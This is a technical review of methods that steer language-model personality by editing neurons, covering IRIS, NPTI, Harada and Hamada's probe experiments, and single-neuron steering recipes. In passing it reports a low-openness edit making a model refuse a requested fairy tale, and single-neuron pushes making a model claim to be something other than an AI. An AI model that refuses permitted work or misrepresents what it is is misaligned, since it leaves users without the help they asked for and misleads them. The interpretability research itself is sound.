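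The vectors also mix personality with subject matter. Suppose a neuron fires on 70% of tokens in extraverted answers about cooking and 58% in introverted ones. For finance, the figures are 30% and 18%. The difference between the poles is 12 points for both topics, so the neuron's link to extraversion is the same. But its entries for the extraverted pole are 0.70 and 0.30, which pushes the two topics apart in the plot.

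The clustering by topic in IRIS's plots could appear even if each trait used the same neurons in every situation, because neurons also cluster by subject when no personality is involved. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B exam questions from 14 subjects and compared the 500 most active feed-forward neurons in each layer. Related subjects shared more of these neurons and formed clear clusters.

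Mischel and Shoda avoided this problem by first scoring each child's behaviour relative to the other children in the same situation, which removed the situation's effect on everyone. The equivalent here would be to plot the difference δ between the poles instead of raw firing frequencies. The number of selected neurons is better evidence, because the selection uses δ. This number varied with the topic, and the share of neurons selected in a layer differed by up to 2.23 percentage points. That suggests some real dependence on topic, although we can't tell from a count whether two topics share the same neurons.

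A second analysis took four topics within one trait, with 1,200 questions each, and found a compact cluster for each topic. It adds little because it used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the topic labels to look for the axes that best separate the topics. It also used raw firing frequencies again.

The topics are also a rough stand-in for situations. Mischel and Shoda distinguish *nominal* situations, such as places and activities, from psychological features, such as criticism or praise, and expect stable patterns mainly for the psychological features. "Money and finance" is a nominal category that covers both refusing a friend a loan and drawing up a budget, which involve different sides of a personality.

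A direct test would be to edit the neurons found for one topic while the model answers questions about another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a similar test for predicting false answers. They trained each classifier on a small set of neurons from one of six domains, such as law or science, and tested it on the other domains. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Neuron sets can evidently be specific to a domain, but this result is about prediction, and personality control may transfer better.

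There is some evidence that one fixed intervention can work across varied situations for certain traits. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) wrote pairs of high and low reactions to the same situation, so that the subject matter largely cancels out within each pair. They then steered a Llama-based model with a single sparse autoencoder feature per trait and tested it on a separate set of everyday dilemmas. Steering up raised the share of extraverted choices from 0.45 to 0.66, and steering down lowered it to 0.40. For neuroticism, the share rose from 0.21 to 0.44 and fell to 0.10, while openness barely moved. These averages could hide situations in which the intervention fails.

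### How IRIS chooses and edits neurons

To raise a trait, IRIS works as follows:

1. It builds a *neuron bank* in advance. For each trait and topic, the bank holds the high and low groups, with every neuron's position, firing frequency, δ and typical high value a₉₅.
2. For a new question, it computes how the model's activations differ between the high and low personality prompts.
3. It takes the cosine similarity cₜ between this difference and the stored firing frequencies for each topic t.
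4. A *softmax* turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1: αₜ = exp(cₜ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ), where the sum runs over all topics.
5. It raises each neuron's gate output g to g + Σₜ αₜ · γ · a₉₅ · f(δₜ), adding only the topics whose high group contains the neuron. The function f is the same as in NPTI.
6. It switches off the low-group neurons of every topic whose weight exceeds a threshold σ, set at 0.10.

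Suppose the bank held only two topics, travel and money, and a question about borrowing for a holiday had a similarity of 0.50 to travel and 0.10 to money. The softmax gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. Take γ = 1.4 and neurons with a₉₅ = 2, for which NPTI's boost is 2.29 at δ = 0.30 and 1.06 at δ = 0.10. The boosts in IRIS are

- 0.60 × 2.29 + 0.40 × 1.06 ≈ 1.8 for a neuron in both high groups, with δ = 0.30 for travel and 0.10 for money;
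- 0.60 × 2.29 ≈ 1.37 for a neuron selected only for travel, with δ = 0.30;
- 0.40 × 2.29 ≈ 0.92 for a neuron selected only for money, with δ = 0.30.

Both weights are above 0.10, so IRIS switches off the low groups of both topics.

With 30 topics, the weights become almost equal. If travel again has a similarity of 0.50 and the other 29 topics have 0.10, travel gets a weight of 0.049 and each of the others 0.033. If two neurons both have a δ of 0.30, one selected only for travel would get a boost of 0.11, and one selected for all 30 topics would get the full 2.29. The formula therefore mostly boosts neurons that separate the poles whatever the topic, rather than neurons specific to the situation.

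No topic would normally reach the threshold for suppression either. If the other 29 topics are equally similar to the question, a topic gets a weight above 0.10 only when its cosine is at least 1.17 higher than theirs, which is more than half the range from −1 to 1. Wei and colleagues found that fluency barely changed between σ = 0.10 and σ = 0.20, as one would expect if neither setting suppressed anything. Perhaps the code sharpens the weights in a way the paper doesn't describe.

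The similarity measure is also flawed because it compares differences, which are usually negative for low-group neurons, with firing frequencies, which are never negative. For example, a topic might have one high and one low neuron, both stored with a frequency of 0.6. If a question on that topic produces differences of +0.2 and −0.2, the cosine is zero even though the question fits the topic perfectly.

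IRIS's ranking of topics carries some information. Wei and colleagues trained a separate text classifier to label each question's topic and checked how often that label was among IRIS's top two topics. On SPBench, their own set of test questions, it was there 13% to 27% of the time, depending on the trait, against 6.7% by chance. On PersonalityBench, the rate was 6.1% for agreeableness, no better than chance, and 13% to 21% for the other traits. They call this high accuracy, which overstates the results.

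The IRIS paper does not report two simple controls that would show whether the matching helps: giving every topic the same weight, and using the weights from an unrelated question. IRIS's advantage over NPTI could therefore come from averaging over topics, which reduces the influence of neurons that separate the poles in only a few topics.

### Scores on two benchmarks

The table compares the two methods on LLaMA-3-8B. SPBench has 90 questions per trait, three for each of the 30 topics in the neuron bank. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and five psychology students rated them as realistic and well suited to bringing out the traits.

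| Trait | PersonalityBench: IRIS | PersonalityBench: NPTI | SPBench: IRIS | SPBench: NPTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.36 | 9.64 | 9.09 | 8.82 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.09 | 9.25 | 8.66 | 8.51 |
| Extraversion | 9.90 | 9.86 | 9.63 | 9.58 |
| Neuroticism | 9.94 | 9.92 | 9.59 | 9.53 |
| Openness | 9.63 | 8.50 | 9.33 | 9.04 |
| Average | 9.59 | 9.43 | 9.26 | 9.09 |

IRIS's whole lead on PersonalityBench comes from openness. Over the other four traits, NPTI averages 9.67 and IRIS 9.57. The NPTI scores were published by Deng and colleagues, who apparently used a strength below 0.9 for openness. IRIS used 1.4, so part of its lead on that trait may come from a stronger edit.

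SPBench gives better evidence, because IRIS is ahead of NPTI on all five traits and the published variances imply a standard error of only about 0.05 for the difference between the averages. IRIS also stayed ahead on both benchmarks when Wei and colleagues varied γ. Its advantage over NPTI is probably real, though small. The detailed personality prompt scored 9.10 on SPBench, about the same as NPTI, and fine-tuning scored 9.27.

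Human raters also preferred IRIS. In the psychology students' ranking, IRIS had the best average rank at 2.18 (lower is better), followed by the detailed prompt at 2.42, NPTI at 2.62 and the simple prompt at 2.78. The students ranked IRIS first 35% of the time and the detailed prompt first 29% of the time. This is the main evidence that readers can prefer a neuron edit to a good prompt, though the margin is about a quarter of a rank.

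### Scores near the maximum

On newer models, the PersonalityBench averages leave little room to separate the two methods:

| Model | IRIS | NPTI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.60 | 9.28 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.89 | 9.83 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.90 | 9.81 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.86 | 9.55 | 0.31 |

IRIS scores 10.00 for neuroticism in all three Qwen3 models, so the judge gave every answer the most extreme rating in the intended direction. In Qwen3-8B, even a perfect method could beat NPTI by only 0.17 points. The differences between the two methods are larger in Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma, where NPTI scores further below the maximum. More than half of the difference in Gemma comes from conscientiousness, on which IRIS scores 9.75 and NPTI 8.90.

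The average score rises and the variance shrinks as models grow from 0.6B to 14B parameters, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that IRIS scales well. But variance has to shrink as scores approach the maximum, because nearly all the ratings are then the same.

The ceiling on ratings also hides exaggeration, because an exaggerated answer can't score higher than one that already has the top rating. The extraverted IRIS answer printed in the paper ends with the same shouted call to keep the party going, three times in a row.

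SPBench was meant to be harder, and most methods score lower on it. The detailed prompt and fine-tuning each drop by about 0.3 points, but the simple prompt gains 0.3. Both neuron methods ran at γ = 1.1 instead of 1.4, which probably explains some of their drop.

### Costs in fluency and usefulness

IRIS averages 9.87 for fluency on PersonalityBench, practically the same as NPTI and slightly below the two prompting methods. It takes 0.15 seconds per question, compared with 0.09 for NPTI, probably because it must process each question under both personality prompts before choosing the weights.

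Averaged over the ten edits, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on GSM8K and by 0.8 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

The edit for low openness, which reduced accuracy on GSM8K the most, can also make the model refuse a task. Asked for a fairy tale about a magical creature, the models steered with NPTI and the simple prompt complained but wrote one. The model steered with IRIS wrote no story and grumbled about people who ask for favours. Wei and colleagues present this as more coherent behaviour for someone low in openness, though they acknowledge elsewhere that steering can compromise instruction following. The reply sounds more disagreeable than closed-minded, because most of it is about not wanting to help others, so the edit for openness may also have affected agreeableness.

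## Neurons selective for questionnaire items: control of probes and control of output

NPTI, DPN-LE and IRIS find neurons by having a model play someone high or low in a trait. Harada and Hamada instead gave models short statements about people and looked for neurons that respond when a statement concerns a particular trait. Their English paper appeared in April 2026, a month after a shorter Japanese version, *大規模言語モデルにおける性格概念の表現位置と操作可能性* (Harada and Hamada, 2026).

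Editing these neurons readily changed a probe's predictions from the model's activations, but it changed the model's answers much less. Harada and Hamada describe this as a gap between controlling a representation and controlling behaviour, and suggest that the rest of the model compensates for the edit. How they chose and edited the neurons could produce much of the gap without any compensation.

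### Naming the trait that a statement measures

The prompts use the 60 statements of the BFI-2 questionnaire, twelve for each Big Five trait. Each prompt contains one statement, the names of the five traits, and an instruction to reply with one name. For "Is polite, courteous to others", the right answer is agreeableness.

This tests whether a model recognises what a statement is about, not whether the model is polite. Half of the statements for each trait describe its low end. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, balanced the questionnaire this way so that people who tend to agree with everything would not get inflated scores. "Shows a lot of enthusiasm" and "Prefers to have others take charge" are therefore both extraversion statements, though the second describes low extraversion.

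Models do well on such tasks. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, gave 21 models nearly the same task with an older 44-item questionnaire. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, while guessing would give 0.2. Han and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models learned the questionnaire in training. Reading comprehension could also explain it, because most statements make their subject obvious. When the researchers hid the key word of a statement, the models recovered it only 34% of the time.

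### How early the trait can be read

For each layer, Harada and Hamada trained a linear probe to identify the trait from the activations at the last token. They trained it on 59 statements, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 60. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, accuracy rose steeply in the early layers and stayed high from about a fifth of the way through the model (around layer 6 in Llama 3) to the end.

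An earlier study had found that personas separate only in deep layers. Harada and Hamada suggest that a model identifies the subject of a short statement while processing its meaning, whereas a persona affects how the model writes. That is plausible, but individual words such as "enthusiasm" may also reveal the trait. A classifier trained only on the words in each statement would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from vocabulary.

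### Selectivity by average precision

To find selective neurons, Harada and Hamada used a method from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. It treats every neuron as a small classifier:

1. Sort the statements by the neuron's value, from highest to lowest. Harada and Hamada use the pre-activation at the last token.
2. At each statement about the target trait, compute the precision, which is the share of statements up to that point that are about the trait.
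3. Average these precisions. The result is the neuron's *average precision* for that trait.

The table shows six statements as ranked by two neurons, with extraversion as the target trait. The rankings are invented, but the wording of the statements comes from EMERGE, an online collection of survey measures.

| Statement | Trait | Rank, neuron A | Rank, neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a lot of enthusiasm | Extraversion | 1 | 2 |
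| Prefers to have others take charge | Extraversion | 3 | 5 |
| Is polite, courteous to others | Agreeableness | 4 | 1 |
| Is persistent, works until the task is finished | Conscientiousness | 6 | 3 |
| Is temperamental, gets emotional easily | Neuroticism | 2 | 6 |
| Is original, comes up with new ideas | Openness | 5 | 4 |

For neuron A, extraversion statements are in first and third place, where the precision is 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83. For neuron B, they are in second and fifth place, so the average precision is (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45.

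A neuron that ranks the twelve target statements first among all 60 scores 1, while a random order scores 0.25 on average. A random order would rank all twelve first about once in 1.4 trillion tries, so a perfect score would not be due to chance, even among 459,000 neurons. But the main interventions use the top 30% of neurons, many of which may be only weakly selective.

Average precision depends only on how the values rank, not on how large they are. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −1 for every extraversion statement and −4 for all the others. It gets a perfect score, but SiLU turns these values into gate outputs of about −0.27 and −0.07, so the neuron contributes little in either case. Raising its pre-activation from −4 to −1 would slightly lower its gate output.

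The score is also higher for neurons that respond to a trait as a topic than for neurons that respond to its high end. A neuron that activates most on the six statements about outgoing people and least on the six about reserved people has an average precision of 0.58, and so does a neuron with the opposite pattern. Both could be in the top 30%, and boosting the selected neurons would then raise them together. There is therefore no particular reason to expect that boosting these "extraversion" neurons would make a model's writing more outgoing.

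### Where the neurons are and how much they overlap

In Llama 3, the 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait are concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and layers 16 to 19. The first group begins at about the depth where the probe becomes accurate. Harada and Hamada think the two groups probably have different functions, but do not settle the question.

They also compared the top 10% of neurons for each pair of traits, using the *Jaccard coefficient*, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of this size would have a coefficient of about 0.053. Every pair had a lower coefficient than this, which they take as evidence that largely separate groups of neurons carry the traits.

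The selection method would tend to produce this result anyway, because the statements for each trait serve as counterexamples for the other four. If a neuron ranks all twelve extraversion statements first, the agreeableness statements can start no higher than 13th place, which limits its average precision for agreeableness to 0.33. Even if the neurons had random values, the sets selected for two traits would therefore overlap less than two sets drawn independently. A better baseline would shuffle the trait labels among the statements and repeat the whole selection. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that they designed their method to find neurons that distinguish one trait from the rest, not neurons shared by several.

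Suau and colleagues found large overlaps with the same score. In RoBERTa-L, the top 1% of units for "chair" (the seat) and "table" (the furniture) had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.46, about 90 times chance. Their units included attention-block outputs as well as feed-forward neurons. The counterexamples for "chair" were sentences without that word, and most were not about related concepts, so one unit could score well for both "chair" and "table".

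The neuron overlaps between traits also don't follow the correlations found in people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to correlate in people but share relatively few selective neurons, while extraversion shares more neurons with several other traits. Harada and Hamada conclude that traits can be correlated in people without sharing neurons in a model. However, Fedzechkina et al. (2026) found in *ExpertLens* that a model's concept representations closely matched those inferred from people's behaviour, so the mismatch for the Big Five may come partly from the selection method or the small set of statements.

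### Moving the probe's answer

The intervention sets neurons to fixed, extreme values:

- *Boosting* sets each neuron selected for the target trait to the 99th percentile of its values on statements about that trait.
- *Suppressing* sets the neurons selected for the statement's true trait to a 1st-percentile value.

Harada and Hamada first edited the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. They tested only statements that the probe had classified correctly without the edit. They counted an edit as successful if it changed the probe's prediction to the target trait, and as spillover if it changed the prediction to any other trait.

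Boosting alone often moved the answer to the target, with little or no spillover. Suppressing alone mostly scattered the answers, with a success rate about a quarter of the total spillover. Combining the two worked best, with little spillover and success rates above 0.8 for some traits. A success rate of 0.8 on 48 statements from the other four traits has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences between traits mean little.

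The high success rate is less surprising than it looks because the probe reads the layer that was edited. A linear probe scores trait c as pᶜ · r + bᶜ, where r is the residual stream and pᶜ and bᶜ are learned. If the edit changes the gate output of neuron i by Δgᵢ, the score changes by

Σ Δgᵢ uᵢ (pᶜ · wᵢ)

with uᵢ and wᵢ the neuron's other input and its output weight vector. No later layer can weaken this effect before the probe reads it. The trait labels used to select the neurons are also the ones used to train the probe. Success wasn't guaranteed, since uᵢ can be negative, but the test strongly favours it.

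The result also doesn't show that the trait is confined to a small part of the layer. The top 30% is about 4,300 neurons, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so together they could in principle push the stream in any direction.

### Moving the model's answer

Harada and Hamada tried to change the model's own answer by editing the top 30% of neurons across all layers, about 138,000 for one target trait. That is more than three times as many as NPTI changes and almost 100 times as many as DPN-LE. They took whichever of the five trait names had the highest probability as the model's answer.

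The edit worked best for extraversion, with fairly little spillover. For agreeableness and neuroticism, it sometimes produced the intended name, but spillover was about as common, often towards extraversion. The effects for conscientiousness and openness were smaller. Editing layer 16 alone, which had worked so well on the probe, had a success rate close to zero.

The Japanese version describes the same pattern but puts the whole-model edit at 10% of the neurons rather than 30%. If both figures are correct, tripling the number of edited neurons did not change the overall pattern.

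Harada and Hamada link the spillover to extraversion's larger overlap with other traits. But "extraversion" may be the model's default answer when an edit disrupts its processing, perhaps because of its position in the list of options. That would also inflate the success rate for extraversion. One could test this by editing random neurons with equally extreme values and counting how often the answer becomes "extraversion".

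The breadth of the traits may explain some of the weaker effects. A workshop paper listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, found no strong set of neurons for the broad relation between products and companies, but removing the neurons for car companies only worked much better. Openness is also broad, combining curiosity, artistic interests and imagination, so searching for each facet separately might find more effective neurons. However, the BFI-2 has only four statements per facet, which is too few for a reliable search.

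### Does the rest of the model compensate?

Harada and Hamada suggest that other components continue to process the statement and counteract or dilute the edit. Later attention blocks could do this by retrieving the original meaning from the statement's unedited tokens, if Harada and Hamada edited the neurons only at the last token, where they measured them.

There is also direct evidence that layers partly cancel each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the contributions of neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response.

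A correction of average size would not explain a success rate near zero. If two neighbouring layers make contributions of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second removes only a fifth of what the first added. But Patrawala and colleagues found some directions that the next layer cancels almost completely, so cancellation could explain the result if the edit lies mostly along those directions.

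Some small edits can still change a one-word answer in this model, despite compensation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct judge whether factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. Giving one neuron in layer 18 the value it had for the other statement in the pair removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct answers.

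They also found that some neurons in later layers oppose this signal, and do so less as it weakens. These neurons are active even without an edit, although their response to one can look like the model repairing itself. The contribution of the main example in Llama changed from −0.10 to +0.25, which is small compared with a total preference of 7.78. An edit to an influential neuron can therefore work despite compensation. This makes it less likely that compensation alone explains the weak control in Harada and Hamada's study, although truth judgements may depend on fewer neurons than trait names do.

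### Readable neurons may be the wrong ones to edit

Another explanation is that the selected neurons distinguish the traits well but have little influence on the answer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the dense directions that best classify a concept are also the best for steering it. They built a range of directions between one designed for classification and the simple mean difference, then compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did.

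The best direction for classifying differs from the mean difference because a good classifier gives less weight to noisy dimensions. Suppose the means of two groups of texts differ by (1, 1) in a two-dimensional residual stream, and the variance within each group is 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. The classifying direction divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.25, 4), almost entirely the second dimension. This is about 41 degrees from the mean difference. If later layers respond mainly to the first dimension, steering along the classifying direction will work less well than steering along the mean difference.

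Average precision has a similar bias because it gives high scores to neurons that separate the statements reliably, even when the difference is tiny. DPN-LE selects neurons almost entirely by the absolute size of the difference. This may help explain why it can change free text with far fewer neurons, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Studies of sparse autoencoder features also suggest that the method of selection affects steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that track a model's input from features that affect its output, and found that few features do both strongly. Removing features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better. In the Gemma-2 models they tested, output features were common only in roughly the last third of the layers. Harada and Hamada's selective neurons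 are concentrated between about 20% and 60% of the depth, where Arad and colleagues found mostly input features or features that did neither well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores gave suboptimal steering across several tasks and steering methods.

The gap between what a probe can read and what steering can change also appears in methods that don't select neurons. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on individual medical questions (r = −0.002). One possible reason, described in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is that a layer can contain information that still needs non-linear processing before it can affect the next word.

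### A crude edit and a task with a right answer

The edit sets neurons to fixed values, so its strength relative to the difference between traits varies from neuron to neuron. With twelve statements per trait, a neuron's 99th percentile is close to its highest value. If a neuron averages 0.2 on statements about the original trait and 0.6 on those about the target, and its 99th percentile is 1.8, boosting it from 0.2 to 1.8 is an increase of four times the difference between the two averages. For a neuron that averages 0.2 and 1.6 and has the same 99th percentile, the same increase is only slightly larger than the difference.

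Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's values on two contrasting statements and Δ is the second value minus the first, setting the neuron to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and −1 sets it to its value for the other statement. With the averages above, the doses for the two neurons are −7 and about −1.3. The less selective neuron gets the more extreme dose, and a top-30% set may contain many such neurons. In their truth task, the response of later neurons levelled off beyond −1, so larger doses also have less effect per unit. Setting thousands of neurons to near-maximum values at once probably puts the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

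Suau and colleagues used a milder edit, setting units to their median value on sentences containing the concept. In GPT-2 Large, setting 50 to 200 units, less than 0.05% of those they analysed, visibly changed the generated text. Setting 200 units for "bird" made the model mostly repeat that word. These are selected examples about concrete words, but they show that average precision can find units with a strong effect on output. Each concept had at least 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, compared with 12 positive and 48 negative statements for each trait in the BFI-2.

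The naming task is also hard to steer because each statement has a correct answer. A successful edit must make the model label "Is polite, courteous to others" as a statement about extraversion, even though the model can still read the statement in its prompt. NPTI's questions have no correct answer, so weak control over trait names does not imply weak control over the personality a model shows in its writing.

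Editing layer 16 and applying a separate probe to each later layer could distinguish compensation from poor neuron selection. If the probes soon detect the original trait again, the later layers are undoing the edit. If they continue to detect the target trait but the model's answer stays the same, the answer does not depend much on the information the probes use.

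## Steering with a single neuron

Harada and Hamada changed about 138,000 neurons at once and gained only limited control over the model's answers. Other researchers have tried changing just one. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described the best-known early example, the *sentiment neuron*, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit of its internal state tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a positive or negative value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

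Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, report a similar result for a social manner. Pushing one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, a small chat model, made a fictional character more distant in text messages. The neuron had a clearly larger effect than three others picked at random, but three is a small sample for judging how unusual it is. The edit is also larger than it sounds, because it adds a long, dense vector to the residual stream.

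### What a dose of 0.3 adds

Chawla and Dhiman edit the neuron's value after gating, so adding δ to neuron i adds δwᵢ to the stream, where wᵢ is its output weight vector. These vectors differ in length, and the same δ would push harder through some neurons than through others. To correct for this, they set

δ = d · m / ‖wᵢ‖

where d is the *dose*, ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the output weight vector, and m is the median length of the residual stream after that layer, measured once without steering. The added vector then has length |d|m whichever neuron supplies it. Suppose m is 10. At a dose of 0.3, a neuron whose output vector has length 0.5 gets an increase of 6, and one whose vector has length 2 gets an increase of 1.5. Both add a vector of length 3.

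Steering mainly turns the stream, by about 17 degrees at a dose of 0.3 and 27 degrees at 0.5. A dose of 0.3 makes the stream only about 4% longer, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.3 to one of length 1 gives a length of √1.09, or about 1.04.

Single-neuron steering adds the neuron's output vector in the same amount at every token, whether or not the neuron would have fired there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed vector that the model adds in an amount that depends on the context. Adding a constant amount removes that dependence, so single-neuron steering is a kind of dense steering that takes its vector from the model's weights instead of computing it from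 contrasting texts. Shone and Dunlap found that output vectors chosen this way steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

Dropping the gate can also push the model in a direction that the neuron never does by itself. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it adds −w, whereas a positive dose would add +w.

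### Catalogues of single-neuron recipes

In autumn 2026, hobbyists began publishing recipes for single-neuron steering. Chawla and Dhiman's sources include neuron-explorer, a code repository by a developer called Lyra, and Neuronary, a website that lists neurons under labels such as "Sleepy". According to Chawla and Dhiman, replication reports by N. Watson and M. Bowling in late October showed that many recipes are fragile or nonspecific. The effects varied with the dose, the test context and *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision.

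They also tried four Neuronary recipes themselves, hoping for a character who was guarded but sometimes warm:

| Recipe | Layer and neuron | Effect on the character's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 21, 9052 | Inserted words such as "partner" |
| Sleepy | 19, 4699 | Introduced sleep-related content |
| Second Guesser | 11, 1807 | Repeated the prompt or dropped the role |
| Secret obsession | 19, 5580 | Repetitive, incoherent text |

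None of them produced the intended manner. This is not quite a failed replication, because the recipes had other labels and "Sleepy" did produce text about sleep. The doses also may not have matched the originals, since m depends on the passage used to measure it. The first two results show that a push can change a character's vocabulary without changing how the character treats the other person. A judge looking for signs of sleepiness might have counted the second result as a success.

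A striking effect is also easy to find by trying enough neurons. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera asked Qwen3-8B "Who are you?" after pushing each of its 442,368 feed-forward neurons alone, once up and once down. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it claim to be a smallpox virus. At this rate, pushing 100 random neurons both ways would produce about eight replies in which the model claims not to be an AI.

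These pushes were much stronger than Chawla and Dhiman's. They started at a dose of 1.25, which would turn the stream by about 51 degrees, and went down in steps to 0.5 if the reply was incoherent. About a third of the replies to strong pushes changed when the only difference was which other prompts the hardware processed in the same batch. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when rerun in three batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no human checked them.

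In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen repeated the exercise on a sample of neurons in Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie often answers as a historical person without any steering, so counting personas would not measure the effect of steering. Breen treats a surprising reply as a lead to follow up. In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson shows 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B that change which country the model names as the owner of a region. Benson chose the prompts to make each neuron's influence visible, so they don't show how often a neuron would affect the answer to an ordinary question.

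Even a reproducible effect may hold only at one steering strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of the four lengths it is scaled to. Hewitt optimised the vector to do this, and the output vectors of ordinary neurons may behave more simply, but a label based on one strength still needs checking at others.

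### The search for a distant manner

Chawla and Dhiman wrote two replies to each of eight messages, one guarded and one eager, in the voice of the same character. For "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded reply begins "Maybe next week" and the eager one "Yes, please!". They ran each reply through the model, averaged every neuron's activation over the reply's tokens, and scored the neuron as

q = (‖wᵢ‖ / m) × (mean guarded activation − mean eager activation)

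The neurons with the largest |q| became candidates, and the sign of q showed which way to push.

Multiplying by ‖wᵢ‖ gives higher scores to neurons that add more to the stream. For example, if a neuron's activation differs by 2 between the two kinds of reply and its output vector has length 0.3, the difference in what it adds has length 0.6. If another neuron in the same layer differs by only 0.5 but has an output vector of length 2, the difference in what it adds has length 1.0. The second neuron ranks higher here, but DPN-LE would rank the first higher because it ignores the output weights.

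The score q is also the dose that would reproduce the neuron's average difference between guarded and eager replies. The paper doesn't report q for the chosen neuron, but if q were 0.02, a dose of 0.3 would be 15 times the average difference. Large multiples are likely in single-neuron steering because one neuron has to produce an effect that normally comes from many.

Eight pairs are too few to rank 294,912 neurons reliably, so the ranking could only suggest candidates for testing. Chawla and Dhiman first contrasted guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant, but the neurons they found either did little or made the character sound like a help desk. The search led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9 (counting from 0) only after they rewrote both sides in the character's own voice. At a dose of 0.6 the character refused coldly on every run, and at −0.6 it was effusively warm.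 At 0.3 it declined an invitation but suggested an alternative, which was closer to what Chawla and Dhiman wanted.

Combining neuron 7515 with an "affection" neuron from Neuronary made the character cute instead of guarded at every dose tested.

### Distance ratings and the dose curve

For the final test, the prompt described the character as Sam, a 27-year-old human texting a friend, and specified no personality. Sam answered eight new social messages and one arithmetic question, three times each. Three language models rated how distant each reply was, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without being told which replies came from a steered model.

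| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

At a dose of 0.3, neuron 7515 raised the rating by 1.5 to 1.8 points. A small part of this increase may come from the arithmetic question, which Sam dodged in two of the three runs. Even if those two replies went from the lowest rating to the highest, they would add only 0.3 points to the average.

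A separate test varied the dose, with twelve replies at each setting. Distance rose and warmth fell up to a dose of 0.4, with some reversals. At 0.5, distance stopped rising and the replies became vaguer instead of colder. In the early screening, under different test conditions, a dose of 0.6 still produced coherent refusals, so the useful range seems to depend on the prompt.

### What random neurons can rule out

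The random neurons received the same dose in the same layer as neuron 7515, so the vectors they added had the same length and differed only in direction. This control was needed because a push of that size can change a model's replies whatever its direction. Sam's unsteered replies were also close to the minimum for distance, so almost any disturbance would raise the rating. For each rater, the highest-scoring random neuron produced 38% to 48% of the increase that neuron 7515 did. Comparing neuron 7515 only with the unsteered model would have made its effect look almost twice as specific as it is.

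Three random neurons are too few to show how rare such an effect is. If none of them matches the chosen neuron, up to 63% of the layer's neurons could still match it at the 95% confidence level. That bound is too high because it doesn't account for how far the three fell short, but testing 50 random neurons from the 9,216 in layer 9 without finding a match would lower it to 6%.

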